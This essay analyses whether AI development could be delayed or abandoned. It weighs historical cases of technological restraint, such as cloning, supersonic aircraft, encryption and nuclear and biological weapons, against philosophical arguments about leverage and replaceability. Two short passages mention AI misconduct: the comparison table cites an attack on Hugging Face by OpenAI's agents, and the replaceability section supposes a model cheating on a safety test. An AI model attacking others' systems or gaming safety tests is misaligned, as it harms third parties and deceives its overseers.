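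In March 2021, British researchers began a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus. Regulators had already authorized several vaccines by then, so the delay of about a year had the same effect as a ban. Restraint has limited challenge trials but not ended them. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious-disease trials, and that one helped a cholera vaccine win American approval in 2016. A December magazine editorial, *Human challenge trials have never been more popular* (2025), argues for more of them.

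### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, when a team in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep. They made 277 attempts and got one live lamb. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys by a similar method. They placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy infants were born. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

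Human cloning could have earned money for fertility clinics and helped people with no other way to have a genetically related child. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case but has not investigated it, so there is no comparable estimate of its value. Companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000 each, and some people would presumably pay much more for a cloned child. If 1,000 families a year paid $1 million each, clinics would earn $1 billion a year, which is a good business but far less than the supposed value of geoengineering.

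Governments reacted to Dolly, the cloned sheep, within months. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in 1997, European countries agreed on a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet no American clinic openly offers cloning. Fear of lawsuits, professional disgrace and federal drug regulators seems to have deterred them.

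Cloning people would also have been dangerous. At the success rates seen in monkeys, a clinic would have to expect many miscarriages, and perhaps sick infants, for every healthy child. The danger is a moral objection, and it is also a commercial one because few investors want to fund a product that could harm most of the children it creates. But animal cloning shows that the method could make money where the law and public opinion allowed it.

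Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. It became much easier after scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

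He Jiankui broke the restraint within about six years, but other scientists did not rush to follow him. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions. As far as anyone has publicly shown, those three children were still the only ones born from edited embryos at the end of 2026.

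This is partly because most parents don't need embryo editing. A couple at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually create several embryos, test them and choose a healthy one. Editing would help the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Parents might want it more for traits such as height or intelligence, but those depend on thousands of genes, and nobody knows how to change enough of them safely.

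Investors have started to challenge the restraint on embryo editing. In 2025, a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, so at least some people probably think the technology is valuable. Human cloning and embryo editing are fairly clear cases of people refusing a technology, but both have modest markets and good substitutes.

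### Supersonic passenger aircraft

Concorde, built by Britain and France, first flew in 1969 and carried paying passengers from 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Manufacturers stood to gain a large new market, and supporters of a rival American aircraft, the Boeing 2707, expected airlines to buy about 500.

Opponents of supersonic airliners objected to the sonic boom, the loud bang people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. In 1964, the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over American land in 1973.

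Poor economics also limited Concorde, so its failure can't be credited to refusal alone. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, and oil prices soared late that year. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them, and they could do so because their governments had absorbed most of the development cost.

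The ban on flights over land is difficult to separate from the poor economics because it reduces sales. Suppose an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop. If airlines buy 500, each sale has to recover $20 million of that. If the ban reduces sales to 50, each has to recover $200 million. Investors would then have sound financial reasons not to fund the aircraft, but the ban would have created those reasons.

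One way to separate them is to look at cases where the ban didn't apply. Airlines could always fly supersonic over the oceans, but nobody built another aircraft to do so after Concorde. The Soviet Union had no such ban and flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata. It carried passengers on only 55 flights before the airline withdrew it in 1978. Boeing relied on the government for most of the money to develop its supersonic airliner even before any ban existed.

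This evidence suggests that supersonic travel would have struggled even without the ban, but the ban may still have mattered. Routes such as New York to Los Angeles might have supported a larger fleet, which might have paid for quieter and more efficient engines. Noise rules and high costs may each have been enough on their own to prevent a large industry.

Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people. No airline offered supersonic flights at the end of 2026. In January 2025, the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the US ban on supersonic flights over land. If airlines buy many supersonic aircraft once they can fly them across the United States, that will be evidence that the ban held back supersonic travel more than Concorde's finances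 suggest.

### A longer list of candidates

Five cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often restraint happens. Matthijs Maas has searched the documented history of technology for inventions that people delayed, dropped or never built, and has listed about 160 candidates. Many still need detailed study.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, describes some technologies that were delayed or abandoned and groups them by cause. Some were missed opportunities, such as the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733 after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Others were delayed because people misunderstood the law. Investors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee stopped an early computer network called OGAS, and the United States gave up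 a plan to improve radio communication by keeping half a billion copper needles in orbit. The essay also lists many weapons, including nuclear and biological ones.

These examples are very different from a decision to refuse a valuable technology. The flying shuttle, for instance, was delayed because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone chose to hold it back. Maas includes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s because the military redirected its funding toward more practical uses. But the AI Now Institute argues that the program had already failed, and if so, canceling it was an ordinary management decision rather than a refusal of something valuable.

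Electric cars are another doubtful example. They sold as well as gasoline cars in the United States in the early 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to customers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and wanted to tour the countryside. A simpler explanation is that the batteries were heavy, charged slowly and gave the cars a short range, problems that battery makers needed most of the following century to fix. Supporters of the cultural explanation can reply that higher sales would have paid for better batteries. The same difficulty arises with supersonic aircraft.

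Maas acknowledges that some developers gave up because they thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that others were stopped by political instability or infighting. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

He also thinks historians can make the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Canceled projects are harder to remember than arms races, and some may survive only as a footnote or leave no public record. So the list probably includes some cases that don't belong and misses others that do. To sort them, researchers would need to know what the people in charge believed at the time about the cost and the payoff, and that evidence may no longer exist for many canceled projects.

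## Do those cases show that AI could be held back?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think that cases such as nuclear power and human cloning are weak evidence about AI. They accept that people can refuse a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Italy could close its reactors because it could burn gas and import electricity. They call cloning a genuine counterexample, but argue that even a fully developed cloning industry would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They expect efforts to prevent a technology to fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they regard nuclear weapons as the true test.

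This rebuttal applies to most of the civilian cases. Couples can test embryos instead of editing them, and airlines can fly below the speed of sound. It applies less well to solar geoengineering, because nothing else would cool the planet so quickly. But the benefits would be spread so widely that few countries would gain much by paying for it alone.

Drago objects that people can create substitutes on purpose. Renewable energy once cost far more than fossil fuels, but became competitive after governments and investors supported it for years when it made no economic sense. Drago wants developers to do something similar with AI by building tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to outcompete such tools in the long run, so they would not count the tools as a close substitute.

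### Printing, machinery and encryption

Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, an effort that Barnett and colleagues say collapsed within five years.

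In each case, the technology already existed. The monarchs wanted printers to print approved books, and Britain wanted to keep using its machines while denying them to others. These examples suggest that once one company has built transformative AI, its government would struggle to keep it from everyone else. They are much weaker evidence about whether governments could delay the first such system.

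Some of the controls also lasted a long time. Parliament began restricting exports of textile machinery in the eighteenth century and repealed the last of the bans in 1843. But Samuel Slater had memorized the design of English cotton-spinning machines and taken it to America in 1789, more than 50 years before the bans ended. No press in the Ottoman Empire printed a book in Ottoman Turkish until 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about how much of that delay official bans caused.

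The American controls on encryption lasted much longer than five years. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on LessWrong, dates them from 1954, when the government classified cryptography as a munition, to 2000, when it dropped most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software. The controls did not stop researchers from discovering new methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and the RSA algorithm made the idea practical soon afterward. But the controls were never meant to prevent invention. As *It Came From Planet Clipper* explains, Americans could make and use strong encryption at home but could not freely export it. Even so, the export rules probably slowed the spread of strong encryption within the United States.

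The Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, would have given people strong encryption while letting the police decrypt their messages with a court order. The government abandoned it in 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that such a policy would hurt American technology companies' growth. By the end of the decade, according to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat*, policymakers had endorsed strong encryption as good for the economy, security and civil liberties. So the controls ended partly because officials no longer wanted them. This case offers little hope that AI could be held back, since AI companies can give the same warning about growth with far more money at stake.

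A federal court also ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but the ruling could make it harder for the United States to ban the publication of better AI methods.

### Could anyone have stopped the first atomic bomb?

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they gave their owners a military advantage that nothing else could match. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard had tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. A study by Grace, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies later got through the Manhattan Project's much tighter security, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

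That history shows how little one scientist could do during a world war, but the warring governments never tried to agree on a ban. Governments came somewhat closer to trying with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one, and argued that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke it. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

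Truman's decision supports Barnett and colleagues' view of how governments behave when they fear a rival, but it doesn't show that the pledge would have failed, because he never tried it.

### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

People have been much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The table compares John F. Kennedy's forecasts with what happened. The forecast for 1964 comes from an October 1960 debate, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). The others come from a March 1963 press conference, quoted in Gard's *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012).

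| Year | Kennedy's forecast | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The count includes Israel from about 1967 and India from its first test in 1974, although Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. In January 2026, nine states together had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

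Kennedy's numbers may have been too high because he was giving a warning. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces the more detailed estimates that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave Kennedy in 1963. McNamara rated how much each country wanted nuclear weapons as well as how soon it could have them. Of the five countries whose motivation he rated moderate or higher, France had already tested a bomb, China and Israel went on to build nuclear weapons, and West Germany and Egypt did not. Of the ten he rated low or very low, only India built them. McNamara estimated that Canada could test a bomb within one or two years, but it never did.

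Weak demand therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and both refused. South Africa built six and dismantled them after ending its program in 1989. In an essay on Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. Only ten countries, including South Africa, are known to have built weapons, so roughly 70% of those programs did not produce any.

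The US State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the mid-1960s, called it unlikely that other countries would abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers kept racing. The superpowers raced for another two decades, but most other countries still abstained.

Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that West Germany and Japan had a substitute for their own bombs, because the United States promised to defend them. But the United States chose to offer this protection, partly so that its allies wouldn't want bombs of their own. A government could similarly offer other countries access to its AI so that they had less reason to develop their own, though this would do little to restrain whichever country was ahead.

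The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the same limitation. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI treaty that came about this way would follow the technology's arrival and so could not delay it.

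Even the limits on spread may not last. SIPRI reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February.

### A treaty and a secret program

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. In April 1972, countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that Britain had drafted a stricter treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed its ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections.

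Soviet leaders had meanwhile approved a huge expansion of their own program. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts it between 1969 and 1971 and notes that the documents are still secret. The program grew to 40–50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The United States and Britain confronted the Soviet government in 1990, after the director of a major laboratory defected. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

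The Soviet Union hid a program employing tens of thousands of people for most of two decades. A country that violated an AI treaty in a similar way could develop transformative AI while every other country kept its promise. Nixon's decision also didn't persuade the Soviets to follow. An American double agent had told them that the United States was secretly continuing its program, though Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that this did not affect their decision.

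But the Soviet Union gained little from cheating. Its stockpiles in 1990 still contained ordinary strains instead of genetically modified ones, and its delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States. The treaty has 189 parties. In August 2026 it still had no formal verification system, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says it has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

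Governments can disagree about how large an advantage a technology offers, so it is hard to say in advance which technologies nobody could resist. A determinist might say that countries gave up biological weapons because such weapons are slow and unpredictable, and because the great powers had nuclear weapons instead. That may explain Nixon's decision, but Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons and still considered biological ones worth an enormous effort.

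In 1995, countries also adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on them. Armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

### How AI compares

The table lists six conditions that made restraint easier in these cases and scores how well each holds for AI in late 2026. The last column gives the best reason to doubt each score.

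| Condition | Example | Score for AI | Reason | Strongest contrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Gas instead of nuclear power | Weak | Nothing else could do most paid work | Existing AI already provides many of the benefits |
| Slow or diffuse gains | Geoengineering | Weak | OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in one quarter | Both had operating losses, and competition passes much of the value to customers |
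| Few producers | Nuclear weapons | Strong for chips, weaker for models | Most AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML | People can copy finished models, and better methods reduce the need for chips |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear reactors | Strong for training | The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city | Developers might spread training over many small sites |
| Harm the public had seen | Chernobyl | Weak | AI has caused no comparable disaster | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped prompt Amodei's call to slow down |
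| Agreement among scientists | Geoengineering research before 2006 | Mixed | 1,386 employees of AI companies supported work on pacing, but companies are still racing | The geoengineering taboo held in a small field, while AI has many researchers with careers at stake |

AI best meets the conditions that would help governments enforce a limit, and falls furthest short on those that would make them want one. Nuclear weapons were similar. They offered large, immediate advantages, but making them required rare materials and large facilities. As a result, a few countries built them quickly and most others never did.

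AI is harder to restrain than a nuclear weapons program in one respect. A government can cancel an unfinished bomb without losing any income, whereas AI companies sell each model while they work on the next one. Maas lists features that helped past restraint but are absent or weaker for AI, including the lack of profitable intermediate uses and control by a single institution, which can end a project with one decision.

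The favorable conditions may not last either. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize), examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterward takes only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no government has a reliable way to prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks smuggled chips would be difficult to track down again, but that the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

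Peter Barnett still thinks governments have time to act if they start tracking chips soon. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep mutual distrust. AI would be harder to inspect, however. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant is recognizable early in its construction, while a data center that trains AI may look just like one that updates a search engine.

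Public concern could make governments more willing to act. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. But signing a statement takes little effort, and a scientific taboo is easier to establish before a field becomes large and profitable.

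Biologists have managed short pauses. In 1974, a group of American researchers called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments until there were safety rules, which scientists devised at the Asilomar conference the following year. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused certain experiments for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, the 1974 halt reduced the research but didn't end it, because Soviet scientists carried on.

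### How much can so few cases prove?

Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, but this history contains only about a dozen well-studied cases, so several explanations can easily fit all of them. Many cases involved both close substitutes and public fear, for example, and either may have mattered most.

The people who collected the cases also chose them for how they ended. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, while Barnett and colleagues listed controls that failed. To find out whether a condition helps, researchers would also need to study technologies that met it and were developed anyway. Advanced computer chips, for example, come from a few companies with enormous factories. Having so few producers makes restraint possible, but it doesn't make anyone want it, and nobody has stopped the chips from improving.

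Some of the restraint is too recent to judge. There has been no credible report of a cloned human in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep. If we knew nothing else about cloning, we could forecast how long this will last with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* years without an event, the chance of another *m* years without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). That gives about a 51% chance that nobody clones a human in the next 30 years, but only 24% for the next century, so three decades of restraint are weak evidence that it will last forever. Restraint can also weaken after decades, as in Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011 but parliament voted in 2026 to prepare for its return.

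Efforts to hold back AI may also have much less room for failure. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units built. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents half of the plants still prevents about half of the waste. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

The arrival date likewise depends on whichever developer gets there first. Suppose ten developers decide independently, each with a 90% chance of holding back. On average only one goes ahead, which would be an excellent result for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. Under a real agreement, each would hold back partly because the others did. That could make it more likely that all ten hold back, but one violation could also lead the rest to stop.

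### Delay or abandonment?

The cases are much stronger evidence that AI could be delayed than that it could be abandoned. Countries have delayed reactors, outdoor geoengineering experiments and the spread of nuclear weapons, often for decades. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with Barnett and colleagues that technology largely shapes society, but responds to their image of water running downhill by pointing out that water can stay frozen for centuries.

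It is harder to say how long a delay to AI could last. The longest delays mostly involved technologies with good substitutes or modest profits, and governments moved quickly when they expected an overwhelming military advantage. These cases therefore don't justify assuming that AI could be delayed for decades while investment stays at its present level. A long delay would be more plausible if the leading governments came to see advanced AI as a danger to themselves, because they would then have less reason to want it first.

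These cases provide little evidence that AI could be permanently abandoned, because none of them shows the whole world permanently refusing a technology that would quickly make its first owner much richer or stronger. Human cloning is the best example of worldwide restraint, but it offers no quick advantage and the restraint is only a generation old. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, but nine other countries still have nuclear weapons.

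But Barnett and colleagues give no example in which the leading powers agreed to prevent such a technology before anyone had it, had a good way to detect cheating, and still failed. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb might have provided one.

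## If the date can hardly be moved, what can present choices still change?

Suppose governments never agree on a long delay, and a company acting alone can postpone advanced AI by only days or weeks. It might then seem that nobody's choices about AI matter much. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A period is pivotal only if choices made in it change the long-run future.
2. The arrival of advanced AI is overdetermined, because several developers would each build it at about the same time.
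3. So the choices people make about AI now have little leverage, and this period isn't pivotal.

Leverage is how much a choice made now changes the value of what happens later. Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI to change the world more than the industrial revolution did.

### Important events and influential choices

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later. In his earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, one time is more influential than another if a donor who cares about the long-run future would rather fund direct work in the first than in the second.

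An event can be very important even if nobody alive can influence it. MacAskill notes that if the risk of human extinction were high but nobody could reduce it, the risk would be only of historical interest. Influence in this sense also requires knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape humanity's whole future but, with no way of knowing this, would have had little influence. People can still be influential without using their influence. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they never spoke to him.

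The objection is therefore right that AI's importance doesn't by itself give anyone leverage, but it wrongly assumes that all choices about AI are choices about when AI arrives.

### What a fixed date leaves open

Even if the arrival date of AI were fixed, present choices could still affect who builds it, how carefully they test it, what laws they have to follow and how well everyone else has prepared. Similarly, nobody can change the day a hurricane reaches the coast, but the number of people it kills depends on building codes, warnings and evacuations.

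Let Δ*t* be the number of years by which a choice delays arrival, and *v* the value of each year of delay, including any preparation people do in that time. Let Δ*m* be how much the choice changes the manner of arrival while the date stays the same, and *w* the value of each unit of that change. Then:

leverage = *v* × Δ*t* + *w* × Δ*m*

If arrival is overdetermined, Δ*t* is close to zero. But leverage is small only if *w* × Δ*m* is also close to zero, so the objection holds only if people can't change how AI arrives or if the manner of its arrival makes no lasting difference.

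People have built the same technology in very different ways, even when they developed it at about the same time. The Soviet Union and the United States started generating nuclear electricity within a few years of each other. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment building. The American reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had one, which kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Barnett and colleagues claim that people will develop technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever they choose, but their examples, such as the telephone and the jet engine, mostly concern which inventions appeared and when.

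A determinist could reply that competition fixes how transformative AI arrives as well as when. If safety takes time or money, a company that skips it gains on its rivals, and they have to skip it too. This is a serious problem for safety practices that are slow or expensive and that no law requires, but less of one for practices that are quick and cheap or that customers and employees want. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that competition can push safety standards down, but he thinks good practices also spread from one company to another. He has an interest in believing this, since it is the reason he gives for founding Anthropic.

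The other premise, that how transformative AI arrives makes no lasting difference, is most plausible in two extreme cases. If even a careless developer would end up with safe AI, more care adds nothing. If nobody can make superintelligence safe with current methods, most safety practices add very little, and changing the date is nearly the only way to affect the outcome. Between these extremes, careful developers have a better chance of making AI safe than careless ones.

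### Comparing a delay with a safety practice

We can compare delaying transformative AI with making its development safer by assuming some numbers. Suppose each extra year of preparation cuts the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. A three-day delay would then cut it by 2 × 3/365, or about 0.016 points. Suppose also that a safety practice would cut the chance of disaster by 1 point if every developer adopted it, without moving the date. That practice would reduce the risk as much as a six-month delay, and about 60 times as much as a three-day delay.

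The table shows how the ranking changes when one assumption changes at a time. All values are percentage points off the chance of disaster.

| Assumption | Three-day delay | One-year delay | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.016 | 2 | 1 |
| A year of preparation is worth only 0.5 points | 0.004 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only one of five equally dangerous developers adopts the practice | 0.016 | 2 | 0.2 |
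| An attempt at a one-year delay has a 10% chance of success, and an attempt to spread the practice has a 50% chance | 0.016 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The one-year delay ranks first in two rows and the safety practice ranks first in the other two. The three-day delay ranks last in all four. With the original numbers, the three-day delay would beat an attempt to spread the practice only if that attempt had less than a 1.6% chance of success.

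The value of preparation is the least certain number. In Gan's model of racing companies, a shared delay of at most a year was worth 28 points, 14 times the figure assumed here, but that model starts from a very high chance of catastrophe. The value may also depend on how companies use the time. Three days could be worth a lot if a company finished a test that revealed a dangerous fault, and nothing if its staff just waited.

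Some choices made now change how transformative AI arrives and could later change when it arrives. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by frontier lab employees, says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking governments to prepare ways to coordinate, not to slow development right away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will need a one-year delay, and a 20% chance that the preparations would then make it possible. If a one-year delay is worth 2 points, as before, the option is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.2 points. That is about 12 times as much as a three-day delay, even though the option will probably go unused.

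### The idle argument

The idea that acting is pointless if the outcome is already settled is much older than AI. Ancient philosophers called one version of it the idle argument, or the lazy argument. *The Lazy Argument* translates Cicero's account, in which a sick person is destined either to recover or not to recover. Whichever outcome is destined will happen whether or not the person calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

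The standard answer comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate determines everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, he distinguished simple outcomes, which happen whatever a person does, from outcomes tied to the actions that cause them. If a patient recovers because of a doctor's treatment, fate includes both the treatment and the recovery. Chrysippus gave the example of a man who is going to wrestle, who still needs an opponent to do so.

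The idle argument depends on confusing "this will happen" with "this will happen whatever anyone does". The AI Futures Project's forecasts, for example, assume that nobody slows down, so they don't show that AI would arrive on the same date if companies stopped racing.

Cicero offers Socrates' death on a particular day as a "simple" outcome, one that will happen whatever he does. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this a poor choice, because when Socrates dies depends on what he does. He was always going to die someday, but he could have lived longer if he had fled Athens instead of staying to drink the hemlock. The arrival of transformative AI could also be certain in the long run while its date depends on what people do.

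Philosophers still disagree about whether the Stoics fully escaped the problem. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one version of the argument, made by a later follower of Aristotle, as a sound objection to their view. A claim of overdetermination is harder to answer than a claim about fate, because it gives a reason to think the outcome doesn't depend on any one person's action. For example, if a second doctor is already on the way, calling the first may make little difference.

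### Does it matter what one person does if someone else would do it anyway?

Replaceability is the degree to which an outcome would stay the same if the next most likely candidate took a person's place. The EA Forum gives an example from Benjamin Todd, who writes about choosing a career. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but someone else would probably have taken the job if the surgeon had turned it down. If the replacement would have saved 97 of those patients, the surgeon's choice of career saved three lives.

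By the same reasoning, an engineer who joins a leading AI company may hardly change the arrival date. But an engineer who joins its safety team may also be easy to replace, so replaceability reduces the credit for good work as well as the blame for harm. Replaceability also depends on more than skill. If two engineers write equally good code but only one would report that a model had cheated on a safety test, replacing one with the other could change how AI arrives without moving the date.

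Even people who can't change the outcome may have a reason to refuse to take part, because they are responsible for what they do themselves. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist, who will make faster progress. Judged only by its results, taking the job looks better. Williams thought this left out George's own commitments and the fact that George himself would be doing the work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes a similar reason for a company to drop out of the AI race. Its leaders might find it unacceptable to destroy humanity themselves, even if they expected someone else to do it anyway.

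Reasoning from replaceability also leads to strange conclusions when people cause harm together. Suppose ten engineers are building a dangerous system that any nine of them could finish. Each can truthfully say that quitting would change nothing, so if each counts only the difference they make alone, the ten totals add up to zero even though together they build the system. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a critic named Allen, who reports having worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Allen doubts that everyone in the mortgage securitization industry could undo the harm they caused even by giving away all the money they had ever made. That harm happened even though many of those people were presumably replaceable.

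### Small chances and joint action

An action can be worthwhile even if it will almost certainly make no difference. More than a thousand people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. One more name would change a government's policy only if it took the total past the point at which officials felt they had to respond.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the government can be persuaded. If it can, it will act once the number of signatures reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 2,000. Each signature then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being decisive. If government action would cut the chance of human extinction by 2 percentage points, a signature cuts it by one in a million on average. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives.

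The result depends on the assumptions. The signature is worth nothing if the government has already decided what to do, and it could have negative value if the statement provokes a backlash. MacAskill also warns that philosophers have no good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits. But the example shows why "my signature probably won't matter" is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

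Other actions have almost no effect unless several people or governments take them together. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if only the first country builds it, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

Suppose the first country values a surviving world under its own leadership at 1 and one under its rival's leadership at *u*. If both go slowly, the world ends up halfway between, worth (1 + *u*)/2. If the rival waits, then:

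- Rushing is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *u*)/2.

Waiting is better if *u* is above about 0.11, meaning the country considers its rival's leadership more than about a ninth as good as its own. But if the rival is going to rush anyway, the country should rush too, because waiting would leave it with a higher chance of extinction and a worse world if people survive. The two countries can keep waiting or keep rushing, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone.

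Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side mainly needs confidence that the other will wait, and a statement, an inspection or a hotline could help build it without directly slowing anyone down. In Gan's main example, by contrast, a company may gain from racing even if its rivals wait, so a promise needs enforcement. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever its rival does, so the countries' beliefs matter as much as their promises.

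### Should anyone hasten what will happen anyway?

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They think the full automation of work will happen anyway, so people should speed it up.

Inevitability alone can't justify hastening the arrival of transformative AI, just as the certainty that a baby will be born doesn't justify inducing labor three months early. If the arrival date is fixed, trying to hasten it is as pointless as trying to delay it. If people can bring the date forward, they can probably push it back too, and they have to decide which is better.

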